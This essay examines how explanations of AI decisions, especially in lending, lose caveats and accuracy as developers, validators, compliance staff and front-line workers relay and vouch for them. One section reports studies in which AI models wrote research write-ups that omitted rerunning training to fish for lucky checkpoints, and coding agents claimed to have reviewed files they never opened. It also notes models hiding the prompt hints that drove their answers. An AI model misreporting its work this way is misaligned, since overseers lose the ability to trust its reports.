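# How explanations of AI behavior change when intermediaries pass them on and vouch for them

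## What is a relayed explanation, and who has to vouch for it?

An explanation of an AI system's behavior is an account of why or how the system produced a particular output, or why it tends to produce certain kinds of output. Banks, insurers and public bodies need such accounts because customers and supervisors expect reasons, and many of their models are too complex for anyone to read directly. The data scientists who can produce an explanation are seldom the people who need it, so they pass it to a model reviewer, a compliance department or a sales desk, and it may end up in a letter to someone whose loan application was rejected.

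A relayed explanation is an account of a model's behavior that reaches its audience through at least one intermediary, meaning a person or system that did not produce the account. For example, a chatbot that rewrites a technical note for customers is an intermediary.

The word "explanation" can mean different things. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. Only the first question is about the model. A model may use a proxy that predicts default well without causing it, so a correct answer to the first question may not answer the second, which may be the one the applicant had in mind. The Bank for International Settlements paper *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition of explanation. US agencies ask how a system uses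 inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD asks whether the people affected can understand the outcome.

Explanations also differ in scope. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) defines a local explanation as one that covers a single prediction and a global explanation as one that covers the behavior of the whole model. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while customers want local ones. An explanation may therefore have to change in scope as well as wording when it is passed on.

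### The forms an explanation takes

Feature attribution, the most familiar form of explanation in finance, assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. SHAP, the best-known method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, treating the inputs as the players and the model's score as the winnings. In principle, it adds the inputs to the calculation one at a time, records how far each one moves the expected score, and averages those movements over every possible order. The shares add up to the difference between this case's score and the average score. Three inputs allow six orders and ten allow more than three million, so software usually estimates the result from a sample. This is one reason two runs with different random seeds can produce different lists of important inputs, a problem Martens and colleagues illustrate with a credit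 score. Such methods can work without access to a model's inner workings. In *Machine learning explainability in finance*, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) applied Shapley values to a model of mortgage default by changing only its inputs and observing its outputs.

Reason codes are shorter still. US lenders must disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit, and often do so in a few standard phrases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the notice rule, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. Acceptable methods include picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only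 just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same person different reasons and both comply. The bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt separately with complex algorithms, but the bureau withdrew it in May 2025.

Model documentation describes the system as a whole. The supervisory guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed require it to include the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations.

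Language models can also easily generate fluent explanations of their own behavior. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned early on that most evaluations of these self-explanations tested whether people found them convincing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount studies that cast doubt on such explanations. In some, researchers cut a model's written reasoning short or put errors into it, and often got the same answer. In others, they planted a biasing hint in the prompt, and the model followed it without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

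Interpretability research, the last form, looks for explanations inside the model. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as a benchmark, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the feature did, the swap probably wouldn't have produced that answer.

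Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, need much less labor per explanation. One copy of the model describes an internal state in English, a second copy tries to rebuild the state from that description alone, and training rewards a close match. Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can identify a state without describing what it does. For example, a description might read "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The second copy may need only the first half to rebuild the state, in which case a false second half could score as well as a true one. The method's developers advise readers to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means, as they did in their own case studies. Most outsiders, however, learned of the method through an announcement or the press, so for them its findings are relayed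 explanations.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly describes what drove the model's output, while a plausible one convinces its audience, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

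Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgment of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because someone who could see whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The argument holds for people who judge by reading. Someone who can delete the words that supposedly mattered and rerun the model to see whether the prediction changes has better evidence. Intermediaries can rarely do this because they usually get the text without the model, so they can assess only plausibility unless someone also sends them test results.

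Intermediaries may also have a stake in the explanations they pass on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. This fits relayed explanations rather well, since a salesperson has more reason to want a convincing account than a developer hunting for a bug does.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful method and suggest asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or group of inputs. A faithful explanation can still lack candor. Martens and colleagues give the case of a lender who truthfully tells a woman that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would have secured approval, but deliberately leaves out that being a man would have done so too.

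### An invented example: the rejected loan

Suppose a bank's loan model rejects an applicant. This example and its figures are invented. A separate explanation tool builds a simpler model that imitates the loan model, and uses it to calculate how far each input moved the applicant's score. A negative number means the input pushed the score toward rejection.

| Input | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Balance volatility (how much the account balance swings) | −0.9 |
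| Short account history | −0.4 |
| Income | +0.3 |

The bank tested the tool and found that the imitation reaches the same decision as the loan model in 92% of cases overall, but in only 70% of cases where the applicant has a short account history, as this one does.

This rate of agreement is called fidelity, and an average can easily hide low fidelity for one group. If one applicant in ten has a short history, the tool matches the model in just over 94% of the other cases, and the overall figure still looks high. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found gaps of this order when it tested four popular explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For some disadvantaged groups, fidelity was up to 21% below the average. The paper compared groups by sex and race, not by length of account history,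 but an average can hide either kind of gap in the same way.

The 70% fidelity figure is the share of decisions on which the imitation matches the loan model, not the chance that the attribution of −0.9 is right. If the two disagree about an applicant, the attribution explains a decision the loan model didn't make. The bank could rule this out by checking whether the imitation also rejected this applicant. Even if it did, it may have reached that decision in a different way from the loan model, so the attribution could still be wrong.

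### Passing a claim on and vouching for it

An employee who forwards the table with the words "these are the tool's results" is passing on a claim about the tool, but one who tells the applicant "the model rejected you because your balance is too volatile" is making a claim about the model. Vouching means putting one's name or office behind a claim so that others may rely on it, whether by signing, approving, certifying or recommending. The wording does not always show whether someone has passed on a claim or made one of their own. A compliance officer's approval stamp gives readers a reason to rely on the same table that a forwarded email would not.

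A signature may confirm at least four claims. The weakest is that the document arrived, which is usually all that customers confirm when they sign for a notice. A signature may also confirm that somebody carried out the stated checks. In the loan example, a validator can truthfully sign that the team compared the imitation with the loan model and found 92% agreement overall and 70% for short histories. The validator needs access to the test records to sign this, but makes no claim about the individual applicant by signing.

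Anyone who vouches that the explanation is faithful is claiming that balance volatility weighed most heavily in this rejection. The two percentages cannot support that claim. Rerunning the loan model with a steadier balance, and then with a longer history, would provide better evidence. The fourth claim, that the system is fit for its use, needs different evidence: error rates, tests for discrimination, a monitoring plan, and a clear statement of which applicants and loans the model is for.

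These four claims do not form a sequence in which each includes the ones before it. A perfectly faithful explanation can show that a system is unfit for use, for instance because it penalizes women. A system can also be fit for use although nobody can fully explain its individual outputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let financial firms use some complex models of limited explainability if the models perform better and the firm adds adequate safeguards. However much a signer has to understand before signing, they should at least know which of the four claims they are vouching for, because "approved" on a cover sheet could mean any of them.

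### The chain from developer to client

The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, is unusually explicit about who handles an explanation. It lists product managers, development teams, the staff who use the model's results, compliance teams, senior management, external auditors and the person who receives the decision. Passing an explanation between them takes "a certain amount of translation and exposition", and the regulator expects organizations to prepare people for this. The guidance is under review after a change in the law, but its description of the work remains useful.

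The table below simplifies the line to five roles in a bank. Practice varies, especially in the last column, and in a small firm one person may fill several roles.

| Role | Receives | Needs | Typically signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its data and the raw attributions | Enough detail to find and correct errors | That the documentation describes the model and its known limits |
| Validator | Documentation, test results and, ideally, the model itself | A global explanation and evidence that the design is sound | That the stated checks took place; often also fitness for a defined use |
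| Compliance officer | The validation report and assurances from the product manager | Traceable reasons, audit records and bias tests | That the system and its notices meet the rules |
| Salesperson or loan officer | A summary, reason codes and perhaps a script | Grounds for this decision that stand up to questions | A recommendation or the notice itself |
| Client | A letter or a conversation | A few factors that he or she can change | Receipt, or a contract |

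The needs in the third column come largely from two sources. Wilson's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report for the CFA Institute, describes what compliance staff, auditors, developers and loan applicants each require. Arya and colleagues discuss a loan case much like the invented one. Their loan officer wants to see similar applicants who got the same result, and their rejected applicant wants to know what to change. Their bank executive cares little about either person and wants assurance that the model's recommendations are mostly reasonable.

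The compliance officer is in the most delicate position, because they may have to vouch for the system on the product manager's word. The ICO suggests that compliance teams and senior managers should expect assurances from the product manager that the system provides adequate explanations to the people it affects, and that these assurances should give them a high-level understanding. Caveats tend to get lost as an explanation is passed on. In the loan example, the developer's test log contains the 70% figure, but the compliance officer may see only the 92% figure, and the loan officer may see neither. The applicant's letter might then list only "balance volatility" and "length of account history".

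When a bank buys a model from a vendor, the chain of explanation gets longer, because the bank hears about the model from the vendor's salespeople before explaining it to its own customers. Vendors may decline to reveal how a proprietary model works. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models. The ICO still holds the organization that uses the system primarily responsible for providing a suitable explanation.

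US credit rules also cover cases where an outside party delivers the lender's notice. Under the CFPB commentary, the lender is not liable for that party's violation if the lender supplied accurate information on time and maintains reasonable procedures to prevent such violations.

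## What changes when an explanation is passed on?

Nobody has to lie for the compliance officer in the loan example to see the explanation tool's 92% overall agreement with the loan model but not its 70% agreement for short account histories. Someone closer to the tests can conclude that the tool works and pass on that conclusion with only the number that best supports it.

### Uncertainty absorption

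In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) named this habit uncertainty absorption. It happens when someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. The next person receives "the tool is reliable" without the test log, treats it as a fact, and may infer something further from it, such as "our rejection letters give accurate reasons". Each conclusion looks as firm as the one before, although nobody has done any more testing.

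According to March and Simon, a recipient who hasn't seen the evidence can judge a message only by its consistency with itself and with other messages, their trust in the sender, and the sender's likely bias. This gives influence to whoever summarizes the evidence first. In a bank, that is usually the model's developer, or the vendor if the bank bought the model.

March and Simon did not treat uncertainty absorption as a defect. A loan officer can't read a test log before every conversation, and an organization in which everyone forwarded all the raw evidence would get little done. But someone who receives only a summary can't tell from it how much doubt was left out. "The tool is reliable" may be an honest summary of either overwhelming or thin evidence.

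Vouching for an explanation probably removes more of its caveats. If an approval form has a box for "approved" but no space to add "except for short account histories", a signer who ticks the box has to leave out any remaining doubts.

### The certainty trough

If doubts disappear along the way, people some distance from a technology should be more confident in it than its builders are. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this pattern among people who worked with US nuclear missiles, and he describes it in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). In his account, the builders have considerable doubts, while people who are committed to the technology but only use it have few. Outsiders who distrust the institutions behind it, or who favor a rival technology, have many. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology. MacKenzie's account contradicts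 the common expectation that the people closest to a technology are the most confident in it and that ignorance breeds fear.

The missile evidence comes from MacKenzie's earlier book, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The United States had never fired a missile along the Arctic route it would take in a war with the Soviet Union. Test missiles flew from California to an atoll in the Pacific, so wartime accuracy had to be inferred from flights along a different path. Guidance engineers knew how much the published figures relied on inference and told MacKenzie about their doubts. Officials who planned around the missiles tended to take the figures as facts. Some outsiders also doubted the figures, including supporters of the crewed bomber, who had their own reasons to be skeptical.

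This evidence consists of interviews and documents. MacKenzie did not survey all three groups on a common scale, and he calls the curve schematic. Still, it suggests that a bank's compliance officers and salespeople would be in the trough, because they rely on a model they did not build and work for the institution that chose it. UBS advisers were in a similar position when they sold clients an options strategy that some of the advisers did not understand.

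Climate models provided a later test. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe is quoted as saying, "The more you know about models, the less you trust them", which fits the builders' end of the curve. But in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen found a less clear pattern after observing and interviewing climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. Many groups build parts of a climate model and use parts that others have built, so it is hard to separate producers from users. She also found that modelers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their own models' shortcomings.

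One group of critics at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado resembles a bank's validators. They were mostly meteorologists experienced in observing the weather, and they wanted a chance to check the models against weather observations. They complained that the modelers had a "fortress mentality" and that outside ideas could not get in, according to a passage from Lahsen's study quoted in *Truth Machines* (2006), a Climate Audit blog post hostile to climate modelers. Lahsen also heard modelers joke about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite when its data contradicted their results.

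Developers may well know of more uncertainties than anyone else and still miss flaws that an experienced user would spot. An organization that passes on all of the developers' caveats therefore still needs someone else to look for flaws the developers missed.

### People retelling a message

MacKenzie and Lahsen describe who holds doubts, but not how quickly information is lost as it passes from person to person. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced a way to measure this in *Remembering* (1932). In his method, serial reproduction, one person reads a text and later writes it down from memory, then the next person does the same with that version, often through a chain of about ten people. His best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that his British participants gradually reshaped until it made sense to them, removing much of the supernatural element.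 Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, so a figure like 70% would probably have disappeared early, and some arguments ended up with the opposite conclusion.

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, applied the method to conversations about a subject closer to product disclosure: the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. They ran 15 chains and analyzed up to ten people in each. The first person, the only one to see the source material, spent 18 minutes reading six media articles, then discussed triclosan with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 units of information in the recorded conversations and tracked each one down the chains.

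In the chain the researchers present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 units. The second speaker repeated 13, and only three reached the end of the chain, all distorted. Later speakers added seven new units, two of which reached the end. Across all 15 chains, the probability that a unit would disappear was high at the first two positions and then settled at about 0.2 per retelling. It did not differ significantly between types of information, such as side effects and personal anecdotes. The researchers did not count caveats separately, so the experiment can't show whether caveats are lost more easily than the claims they qualify.

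The chains also diverged, even though they all started from the same articles. When the researchers compared two chains, on average 53% of the units in one were missing from the other at the first position, and 87% at the tenth. Bank branches that receive the same briefing could similarly end up giving their clients different explanations.

The overall impression of danger survived better than the facts behind it. Both reassuring and alarming statements became rarer, but the reassuring ones disappeared faster. On the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the data, the tenth speaker made about 24% as many alarming statements as the first, but only 11% as many reassuring ones. People who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to filter out more of the reassuring statements, with a modest correlation of 0.25. Listeners moved an estimated 45% of the way from their earlier view toward the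 tone of what they had heard.

This does not mean that bad news is always passed on better than good news, because the participants adjusted the message to fit their existing views. They were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, with an average concern of about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the researchers' computer simulations, a perfectly balanced message passed along a chain of like-minded people ended up expressing what those people had believed at the start. A sales team that believes in its product could plausibly make a message more reassuring.

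The participants also had no notes, were paid a flat 15 euros, and lost nothing if they got the message wrong. A compliance officer, by contrast, has documents to consult and a job to protect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about briefings, phone calls and sales conversations than about written reports.

### Language models relaying text

Information can drift even when a language model summarizes a report with the whole text available and doesn't need to rely on memory as Bartlett's participants did. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) used the chain design from research on people. They had each model pass its version of a text to the next and tracked properties such as positivity, difficulty and length.

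*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025) measured whether facts survive repeated translation. Small language models translated passages of 100 to 200 words from news articles, book summaries and film scripts into another language and back 100 times. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then compared the facts in each version with those in the original. In one chain through Thai, the original article was about a truck driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. By the tenth round, the story was about a bus that was fined $50,000, and by the hundredth, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock.

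Translating through French did much less damage than translating through Thai. Among the chains that mixed several models and languages, those that passed through four other languages in every round lost facts fastest. Their average factual score after ten rounds, or fifty translations, was 0.054 out of 1.

Rephrasing within English is closer to what happens to an explanation in a bank. Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase 30 news texts over 100 rounds, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The texts still lost facts steadily, and a chain that mixed three models lost more than any of the three did alone.

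Mohamed and colleagues found two ways to reduce the loss in translation. One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. With the temperature near zero, the texts lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. The other was to give stricter instructions, including not to add, omit or modify any detail.

The models in this study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which was small even in early 2025, and a bank would not rewrite an explanation 100 times. The results show that small losses accumulate when each version is the only source for the next, but they are weak evidence of how much a current model would lose in four steps.

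A single summary can be enough to remove a qualification. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for claims that were broader than the original, such as a result about the patients in one trial restated as a claim about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, and most of the ten models did so even when explicitly asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. These models are now old, but the same error matters in the loan example, where "92% overall, 70% for short histories" can easily become "the tool is accurate".

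Newer models are far more capable, yet their reports on their own work can still leave out doubts about it. The research group Epoch AI asked two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for training AI models. The target was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

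The write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also explained the new methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

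The write-ups misled by leaving information out, though Owen and Bye point out that they were not directly untrue. Uncertainty absorption also leaves information out, but here it was missing before any intermediary handled the text. Owen and Bye could see the omissions because they also had the models' transcripts. It is unclear whether the models were cheating on purpose or were confused, and these are early results from a single research task.

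In a larger comparison, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026, *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*) asked 12 AI agents to review collections of code or text files and checked their final reports against records of which files they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, or slightly more than half of all runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such overclaims as in runs where they opened every file. When agents handed some of the work to subagents, they covered more files, but their reports were still misleading.

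This affects even modest vouching, where a validator signs only that somebody carried out the stated checks. If an agent did the checking, the validator needs a record of what the agent opened, because the agent's own report is not good evidence.

### What a relayer cannot add

Better writing can't restore information that an intermediary never received. The data processing inequality is the exact version of this point in information theory. It uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average.

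Let X be a fact about the loan model, such as whether balance volatility weighed most heavily in a rejection. Let Y be the validator's report and Z the loan officer's account of that report. If the loan officer knows about the model only from the report, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The loan officer's account can contain at most as much information about the model as the report did.

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what the report and the account together reveal about the model: start with the report and add whatever is new in the account, or start with the account and add whatever is new in the report. Both ways must give the same total:

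I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who already knows the report learns nothing new about the model from the account, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

The same limit applies to a chatbot that turns the report into a page of friendly reasons. Any detail about the model that doesn't follow from the report is a guess, however well it reads. Intermediaries can make an explanation more plausible, but without access to the model they can't discover anything that would make it more faithful.

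A careful translation may keep all the information, in which case the two sides of the inequality are equal. The inequality also stops applying when an intermediary has another source. A validator who reruns the loan model with a steadier balance learns something that was not in the developer's documents. A compliance officer may remember that a similar tool performed badly on customers with little data, although that is only indirect evidence about this one. The limit covers only information about the model, so a loan officer who knows nothing about how it works can still add useful facts about the bank's other loans or the applicant's right to complain.

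### Two calculations on the loan example

An explanation that goes from the developer to the validator, the compliance officer, the loan officer and finally the applicant crosses four links. Suppose the developer includes the caveat about short account histories. Suppose too that each person who passes the explanation on keeps the caveat with probability 0.8, regardless of what the others do, and that nobody restores it once it is gone. The probability that it reaches the applicant is

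0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

Four fairly careful people in a row will therefore lose the caveat more often than not.

The other calculation concerns a claim that is either true or false, such as "balance volatility weighed most heavily in this rejection". Suppose the developer's claim is correct and has a 0.1 probability of being reversed at each of the four links. A second reversal cancels the first, so the applicant receives the wrong answer only after one reversal or three. The probability of one reversal is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 0.2916, and the probability of three is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9, or 0.0036. The total is 0.295, so the applicant receives the wrong answer about 30% of the time.

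The table gives the results after each link. The last column applies the data processing inequality to the true-or-false claim. Before anyone hears about it, the claim is as likely to be true as false, so a fully reliable answer would provide one bit of information.

| Links | Probability that the caveat survives | Probability that the claim is wrong | Information left about the claim, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
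| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

An answer that is right 70% of the time has lost nearly nine-tenths of the original information; a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The 30% error rate covers only errors made in passing the claim on, not errors in the explanation tool's original output.

### Which assumptions fail in real organizations

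The loss rate is unlikely to be the same at every link. Moussaïd and colleagues found a loss rate of about 0.2 at later positions, which matches the 0.8 probability of keeping a caveat in the calculation, but a much higher rate at the start. In their typical chain, the second speaker repeated only 13 of 30 units. If the first link kept a caveat at that rate and the other three each kept it with probability 0.8, the caveat would reach the applicant only 22% of the time.

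The links aren't independent either. If the bank's report template has no field for caveats about subgroups, every explanation that uses it may lose them at the same point, whereas a required field may preserve nearly all of them. An average of 41% could describe a bank where every caveat has a similar chance of surviving, or one where some departments lose almost all caveats and others almost none, which would be easier to fix.

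Errors also tend to turn bad news into good news more often than the reverse. The calculation treats both changes as equally likely, which is unlikely to be true when a sales department passes on the explanation. Suppose instead that each link has a 0.1 probability of turning an unwelcome claim into a welcome one, and that the reverse never happens. After four links, 34% of unwelcome claims would have become welcome ones, while all welcome claims would be unchanged. A client would then have more reason to doubt a reassuring explanation than an alarming one.

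It also helps that people in organizations can ask questions, go back to the original document, or hear the same thing from two colleagues. A compliance officer who can phone the developer has in effect shortened the chain. If a caveat traveled by two separate routes of four links each, at least one copy would arrive about 65% of the time. In practice, the two routes often start from the same summary, and then the second adds very little.

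Some bank staff hide the AI's output from clients and give their own reasons instead, a practice called masking. Neither calculation covers this case, because the client receives no version of the original claim.

### When summarizing helps

The data processing inequality implies that a summary of the full test log can't contain more information about the tool than the log itself. But it doesn't account for the reader's time or training. A loan officer with ten minutes would probably learn more about the tool from one good page than from 80 pages of test results. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs only a few factors.

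An omission does harm if the missing item would have changed what the reader does. A summary can usually leave out the random seed that the developer used in a test. The 70% figure matters more because it concerns applicants like this one, and a loan officer who knew it might ask for a second check before giving balance volatility as the reason. The same figure would matter much less for an applicant with a ten-year account history. Whoever writes the summary therefore has to know what decision the reader faces, and a developer who writes one summary for everybody usually doesn't know this.

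Putting a caveat in the same sentence as the claim it limits also helps. "The tool agrees with the loan model in 92% of cases, but in only 70% for customers with a short history" leaves out most of a test log but keeps the part that matters here. The next person could still cut the second half, but would have to do so deliberately, whereas a caveat in an appendix can be lost because nobody attached the file.

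## What do developers and front-line staff tell clients?

Developers often misjudge what readers need, even when they write directly for the people their model will affect and no intermediary can drop a caveat.

### Developers writing for nurses and patients

In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) tested whether written policy helps developers explain a model to ordinary users. Their 124 participants were taking a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning, and most had some work experience as software engineers or data scientists. The assignment, about eight hours' work, concerned an imaginary smartphone app that photographs the eye and rates diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would use the app in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Participants had to explain in writing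 the system as a whole and two individual results, for readers they chose. Most chose medical professionals, and about half chose patients, often in addition to other readers.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of six versions of a policy. The short text, a single sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called for plain-language documentation, the name of whoever is responsible for the system, and clear explanations of outcomes. The long text added a checklist covering the system's limitations, ways to report harm, and an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. Each text came with the stated purpose of preserving people's dignity, the stated purpose of helping people and AI work together, or no stated purpose.

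The researchers then scored every solution against nine of the policy's requirements. Of the participants, 82% reported how accurate the model was, and 68% explained individual results in a way that at least a machine learning expert could follow. Only 2% wrote explanations that the researchers judged clear and accessible to non-technical users. Nearly all participants highlighted the parts of the eye image that influenced the result, but many did not explain how to read the picture. Four in five reported Cohen's kappa, a statistic that few patients will know. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a string of numbers.

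Participants who received the checklist were more likely to describe the system's limitations and how to report harm, although many still left these out. The checklist made no detectable difference to whether the explanations were clear. The stated purpose changed almost nothing, except that participants who read about people and AI working together mentioned limitations more often.

Abba Omar and colleagues think that participants wrote for themselves. They used the software tools and accuracy measures they already knew, and did not imagine a volunteer holding a phone in a patient's living room. A developer can't learn what that volunteer needs to know from an instruction to write plainly. Participants were also poor judges of their own writing. The researchers agreed with only two of the 31 who claimed to have evidence that they had met the plain-language requirement. Some participants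 didn't see such writing as their job, and one objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

Some solutions included a table of the patient groups for which the model was less reliable, but included no instruction for health workers to take more care with those patients. The caveat was available, as the 70% figure was in the loan example's test log, but a nurse would have had to find it among the statistics.

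The participants had no training in the disease or in communicating with patients, and a real manufacturer's developers would probably know more about both. No nurses or patients read the explanations, so the scores reflect only the researchers' judgment, but 2% is very low even if the researchers marked harshly.

### Experts who present decisions they did not make

Many clients hear about a decision from front-line staff instead. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, compared three workplaces where management had introduced AI to take over decisions from experts. Loan consultants at a large German bank, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm could not easily overrule the AI, but still had to present its decisions to clients. The consultants' clients were loan customers, but the other two groups' clients were colleagues.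 The sorters reported to the supply chain managers who shipped the seeds, and the recruiters to the senior managers who interviewed the candidates.

The researchers each studied one workplace, observing the bank for about 31 days, the seed company for 170 and the consumer goods firm for 180. They also conducted 70 interviews and informal conversations at the bank and 23 at the seed company. The number for the recruitment study is uncertain because the paper's text gives 46, but its table lists 35 recruiters and 21 senior managers, a total of 56.

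All three AI tools produced material to help the experts explain the model's decisions, such as a list of reasons or a graph. Like the imitation model in the loan example, this material only approximated why the model had reached its decision, so an expert who passed it on unchanged could still have given the client a wrong explanation.

### Loan consultants and masking

Until 2017, the bank's consultants had considerable freedom in deciding on loans. They could approve a borderline case at a higher interest rate, and they explained rejections in terms that customers understood, such as existing debts. Then management introduced a model that made the decision once the consultant had entered the customer's data. For each rejection, it produced a page of reasons, which often puzzled the consultants. One complained that the system could reject someone with an above-average income and no debts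 because of an "unstable financial situation".

The consultants responded by masking. They hid the page, for instance by keeping the screen turned away from the customer, and gave their own reasons. In one meeting the researchers observed, a consultant looked at the screen and told a customer that the problem was his credit history. The customer was surprised and said he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry he didn't know about, and the customer gave up, saying "Mhm, okay, weird".

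Mayer and colleagues do not report what was on the screen, so the consultant's reason may have been the one the system gave. But consultants admitted to making reasons up. If the screen showed low income as the reason and the consultant could see that the customer earned more than average, they might instead blame a new income threshold or a bad credit history. One consultant found it convenient to mention inflation or the currency market, and asked, "How should the customer know?"

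A customer can request their credit record and see that it has no negative entries, but they cannot check a threshold inside the bank. An invented reason may also lead the customer to fix the wrong thing. In the loan example, someone who believed that credit history was the problem might spend months trying to improve it without addressing the volatile balance.

The consultants masked the AI's output because they feared that customers would no longer see a need for them. They hid plenty of doubts about the system, unlike users in the certainty trough, who have few doubts about a technology, and unlike sellers who sincerely believe the false things they tell clients.

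The consultants also had little reason to stop masking. Most customers applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years, and felt they knew too little to argue. "I guess you know best", one said. Another considered trying a different bank. The consultants rarely heard criticism, and largely continued to mask. When a researcher last visited in 2025, managers were worried that customers would see no point in coming to a branch.

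Not all bank staff make up a reason. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers, including five bankers and loan officers who had to explain automated loan decisions. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations. The system had approved one and rejected the other, and he could only say, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry". This was honest, but it gave the customer nothing to act on. The bank staff wanted to know which factors had led to a rejection and which changes might reverse it. Two branch managers also thought the system had missed the context of bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters, but they had few ways to add it. Five interviews are too few to show whether masking is rarer in US banks than in the German one.

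*Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) reports something similar in passenger transport. Drivers had to explain automated decisions about routes, pickups and the order of drop-offs. They had no access to the system's logic, so they improvised plausible reasons from experience and available cues. Passengers heard these explanations without learning how the drivers had arrived at them.

### Seed sorters and enhancing

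The seed sorters also started by masking. They judged seeds by sight and touch until the company installed machines that combined X-ray and other images with a model trained to recognize good seeds. When the model rated a batch as poor, the sorters looked for a visible defect and blamed that. "You say something about the color or the size", one explained, even if the model's rating was based on something else.

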